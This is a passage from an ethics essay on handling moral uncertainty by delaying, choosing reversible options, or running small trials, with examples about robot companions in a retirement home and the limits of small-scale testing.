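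When neither the intuition nor the calculation deserves much trust, people can sometimes avoid relying on either, most simply by waiting. The keeper can tell his friend that he won't hand over the weapons today, and talk to the friend's family in the meantime. Waiting also removes one of Hare's reasons for relying on intuition, the lack of time to think. A feeling like Kass's repugnance may also justify a pause even if it can't justify a ban. But delay is useful only if people will learn something by waiting, and it can do harm. A doctor who puts off a decision about a patient on a ventilator may be keeping the machine from someone else who needs it.

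People can also choose something they can undo. Suppose an intuition favors one act and a calculation another, each is equally likely to be right, and a permanent mistake means a loss of 100. Choosing at once means an average loss of 50. If a trial means a loss of 10 but reveals which act is right, and undoing the wrong one adds 5, the average loss falls to 12.5. The retirement home's managers could offer the companions for a month to residents who ask for them, and keep arranging family visits. But some choices are harder to undo than they look. After a month, a resident may be so attached to her companion that taking it away would hurt her. And someone who copies a mind may not be able to undo it by deleting the copy, because that might be killing a person.

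A smaller step limits the damage if the decision is wrong. If the managers try the companions with six residents instead of sixty, fewer families will drift away. But small trials are bad at revealing harms that depend on scale. The small convenience that very slightly endangers everyone it reaches would almost certainly harm nobody in a one-village trial, but it could kill many people once it reached millions. Before expanding a successful trial, its organizers therefore need to ask which of the conditions that made it safe will change.
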